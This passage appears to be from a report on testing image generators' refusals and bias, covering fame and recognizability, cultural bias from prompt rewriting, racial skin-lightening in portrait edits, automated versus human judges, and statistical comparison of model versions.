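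A test must separate fame's effect on whether a generator refuses to depict someone from its effect on whether the generator can produce a recognizable picture. Hoag and colleagues found that generators refused the more popular people, characters and brands only 1.2 times as often as the less popular ones, but produced recognizable pictures of the popular ones 1.7 times as often. A little-known legislator may seem well protected only because the model has never learned their face. To compare guardrails fairly, testers could first check whether the model has learned each face, as the NAMESAKES probes do, and then compare refusals among the people whose faces it has learned. Hoag and colleagues used a language model to identify the less popular subjects, which probably excluded the truly obscure.

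They found little difference between Eastern and Western subjects on average, but systems may treat political requests less evenly. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent three systems 8,960 prompts in 15 languages about everyday life, politics and other subjects. After up to five retries, DALL·E 3 still blocked 152 prompts and GPT-Image-1.5 blocked 105, disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries. Imagen 4 blocked none. The numbers are small and the prompts did not name politicians, but the pattern is a good reason to include leaders from many countries in a test. For example, a test limited to Americans would have missed Midjourney's old ban on images of Xi Jinping.

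Urman and colleagues mainly studied how these systems silently rewrite prompts before making a picture. The rewriting added more cultural stereotypes for non-Western countries than for the United States. It can also spoil a paired test, because two requests that differ only in the senator's name may differ in several other words when they reach the image model. Testers should save the rewritten prompts when the developer interface reveals them.

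Race can affect both whether a generator refuses a request and what it draws. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, GPT's refusals varied with the race and sexual orientation named in the request, but also with the collection the synthetic faces came from. After five attempts, GPT still refused 16.6 percent of the requests with faces from one collection and 29.9 percent with faces from another. A tester who took Black faces from one collection and white faces from another could mistake a difference between the collections for racial discrimination.

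In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing all 84 of their portraits from one dataset, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. They used three open image editors to make 20 separate edits of each portrait, such as making the person look like a chief executive or a wheelchair user, producing 5,040 pictures. Automated judges found lighter skin in 72 to 75 percent of the edits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44 percent for white people. The judges also found an apparent change of race in 14 percent of the edits of Indian people and 1 percent of those of white people.

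None of this would appear in a count of refusals, because the editors returned a picture each time. But a Black woman who asks for a cartoon of herself and gets a lighter-skinned stranger has received worse service than a white user, even though the system allowed both requests.

The automated judges may have exaggerated the lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change, their average scores for the three editors were 3.46 to 3.64 on a sample of 500 pictures, while human raters gave 3.18 to 3.22. People saw only about a third as much lightening, although their ratings also differed significantly by race. The automated judges also overrated how well editors made the requested changes. For one editor, they gave an average of 3.90 out of 5 and people gave 2.97, so a fully automated test would miss many requests that the editor had not carried out. Seo and colleagues used only one portrait per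 combination, so they can't rule out that some differences came from individual faces. A larger test should use several people in each group.

### Testing again after a change

Results go out of date when a company changes its model, filters or policy. The Tow Center had found Gemini to be one of the most restrictive systems, but CJR reported that weeks later, after an image release in October 2025, Gemini allowed realistic pictures of Trump, Joe Biden, Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.

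Users can notice a change before a company announces it. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber complained that harmless portrait requests had begun to fail on July 15, 2026. A request for a smiling woman on a white background still worked, but one for a smiling woman holding a notebook did not. One user's report can't establish the cause. A company could detect a fault like this within hours by sending its system a few hundred ordinary, allowed portrait requests every day.

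To compare an old system with a new one, testers should send both the same requests. OpenAI did this for Images 2.5 and used McNemar's test, which considers only the requests on which the two systems had different outcomes. Suppose that an old system fails on 20 of 1,000 forbidden requests and a new one on 12. They fail together on 5, so 15 requests fail only on the old system and 7 only on the new one. If neither system were better, each of these 22 requests would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

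$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{22}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22}\approx 0.13$$

The failure rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.2 percent, but chance could easily explain the difference. OpenAI similarly found that unsafe pictures reached users less often in most categories than with Images 2.0, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

A fixed set of requests makes such comparisons possible, but developers may gradually tune the system to it. Testers therefore also need requests the developers have not seen, with new people and new wording. They should also repeat the realism ratings, since newer models tend to make more convincing pictures.
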